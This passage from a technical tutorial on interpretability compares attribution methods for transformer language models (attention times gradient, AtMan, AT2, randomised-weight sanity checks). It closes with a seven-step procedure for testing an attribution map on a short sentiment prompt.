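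With one contradicting passage, the scores from replacing tokens typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. MechLight removed about 17%, and the other two methods about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed the most, at 25%, compared with 18% for replacing tokens. MechLight has some advantage because it is given both candidate answers, while the other methods score only the answer the model gave.

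Integrated gradients and attention had done well in removal tests on the same models, so good results in a removal test don't guarantee that a method shows which source the model used. In long texts, the two attention-based methods also favored the earlier passage, and the other two methods favored the later one. Sun and colleagues found the same bias after swapping the passages, so the content didn't cause it. An attention-times-gradient map could have a similar bias, and swapping the two worked examples in the film prompt would be a simple way to check.

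Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, also used known answers, which were phrases marked in Wikipedia paragraphs. AtMan multiplies all the attention logits for one token by 0.1, in every head and layer, and records how much the loss changes. It needs a forward pass for each token but no backward pass, which saves a lot of memory. Its average precision on GPT-J was 73.7, against 72.7 for the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, which is related to attention times gradient, and 49.5 for integrated gradients. The test measures whether a method finds the phrase that people marked, which need not be what the model used. AtMan also doesn't always suppress the token, because shrinking a negative attention logit moves it up towards zero, which can increase the attention to that token.

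### Learning how much to trust each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used removals to train a method as well as to test it. Their method, AT2, gives each head one coefficient and scores a source by adding up the attention it receives, weighted by these coefficients:

score(j) = Σ_h θ_h A_h,j

The sum runs over all heads in all layers, and A_h,j is the attention of head h to source j, averaged over the generated tokens. To find the coefficients, they masked a random half of the sources 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, then chose the coefficients that best predicted the model's probability of producing the same text. This takes about 64,000 forward passes but is done only once per model.

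The AT2 paper measured success by the fall in log probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and by the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects over many random removals. The second measure tests the whole set of scores, not just the highest. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for every new text. It consistently beat plain averages of attention and a gradient baseline. That baseline was the size of the gradient at each input token, so this result doesn't show how AT2 would compare with attention times gradient.

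The product multiplies each attention weight by v_j · g_i, which differs for every connection and every prompt, while AT2 replaces this factor with a constant for each head. AT2's success suggests that much of what makes an attention weight matter is a stable property of the head. But the gradient can show when the same head helps on one prompt and hurts on another, which a constant can't. It would be useful to compare the two methods directly on single connections. The closest existing test of how connections are ranked is still Serrano and Smith's, on models with one or two attention layers.

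### A network with random weights

A map can look meaningful for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking maps for image classifiers by replacing the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputing the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients passed this check, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, produced much the same map after they randomised the upper layers. They also showed that when a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the outline of the input can remain visible even if the gradient is pure noise.

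Attention times gradient is a product of the same kind, with the attention weight in place of the input. In the three-token example, the sink has a weight of 0.70 and the text word 0.10. If their gradients were independent random numbers from a normal distribution around zero, the sink would still have the larger absolute score 91% of the time. A map may therefore resemble the attention heatmap regardless of the gradients when attention is very uneven. Shuffling the gradients within each row of a real map, but not the weights, shows how much of the pattern comes from attention alone.

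Randomising the whole network tests for patterns that come from the architecture. Attention in an untrained transformer is typically spread almost evenly, so a short row has larger weights than a long one. In the film prompt, the average weight would be about 0.11 in the row of "Positive", which has 9 permitted entries, and 0.04 in the row of the final token, which has 27. The larger weights favour connections into the label words. But a label word affects the loss only through later attention, which makes its gradient smaller. It is hard to guess the net effect of these two differences, but it is easy to measure.

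Most studies of attention-times-gradient maps don't include this check. The nearest result for heads comes from Michel and colleagues, who pruned a smaller translation model at different stages of training. During the first two passes through the training data, quality fell linearly with the share of heads removed, so removing low-scoring heads did no less damage than removing others. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the quality. The difference between important and unimportant heads therefore comes from training, as it should.

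### Checking a new map

A researcher can test a map of the film prompt in an afternoon, because the prompt is short and each test needs only a forward pass.

1. **Fix the scalar first.** Take the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative" at the final token, keep the sign, and use the same number for the map and for every measurement afterwards. Choosing the scalar after seeing several maps makes it easy to pick the one that looks best.

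2. **Choose connections and controls.** Take the 50 connections with the largest absolute scores. For each, add a control from the same row of the same head, with the most similar attention weight available. The two share the same gradient at the head's output, so most of the difference between their scores comes from their value vectors. Then add 50 connections at random. Leave out those that cannot affect the answer, such as the 351 in each head of the last layer, because their scores and effects agree at exactly zero for any model.

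3. **Run a random network.** Compute the same map, and the same averages, for several copies of the architecture with random weights. Any pattern that appears there as strongly as in the trained model needs no explanation in terms of learning.

4. **Delete and mask each connection separately.** For 150 connections this takes 300 forward passes. With a logit difference as the scalar, a positive score predicts that deletion will lower the scalar by that amount. Compare masking with the estimate from the attention logits.

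5. **Correlate predicted and actual changes.** A rank correlation tests the order, but signs and sizes need a separate look. It matters which experiment supplies the actual changes. In the three-token example, the predictions from the scores have a rank correlation of 1 with the effects of deletion and 0.5 with those of masking, while the predictions from the attention logits have a correlation of 1 with masking. Report the 50 random connections separately, because selecting connections for extreme scores tends to raise the correlation. With 50 connections, values between about −0.28 and 0.28 are compatible with no relationship.

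6. **Delete groups.** Delete all 50 top connections together, and compare the change with that from 50 random groups of the same size, matched by layer and destination. If the top group has a larger effect than every random group, the chance of this happening by luck is about 1 in 51. Connections that stand in for each other, which single deletions miss, will appear here as a joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate ones.

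7. **Repeat on other prompts.** Use new reviews, swap the order of the two worked examples, and reword the template. Keep the scalar and the selection rule from the first prompt, and report the spread of the correlations along with their average.
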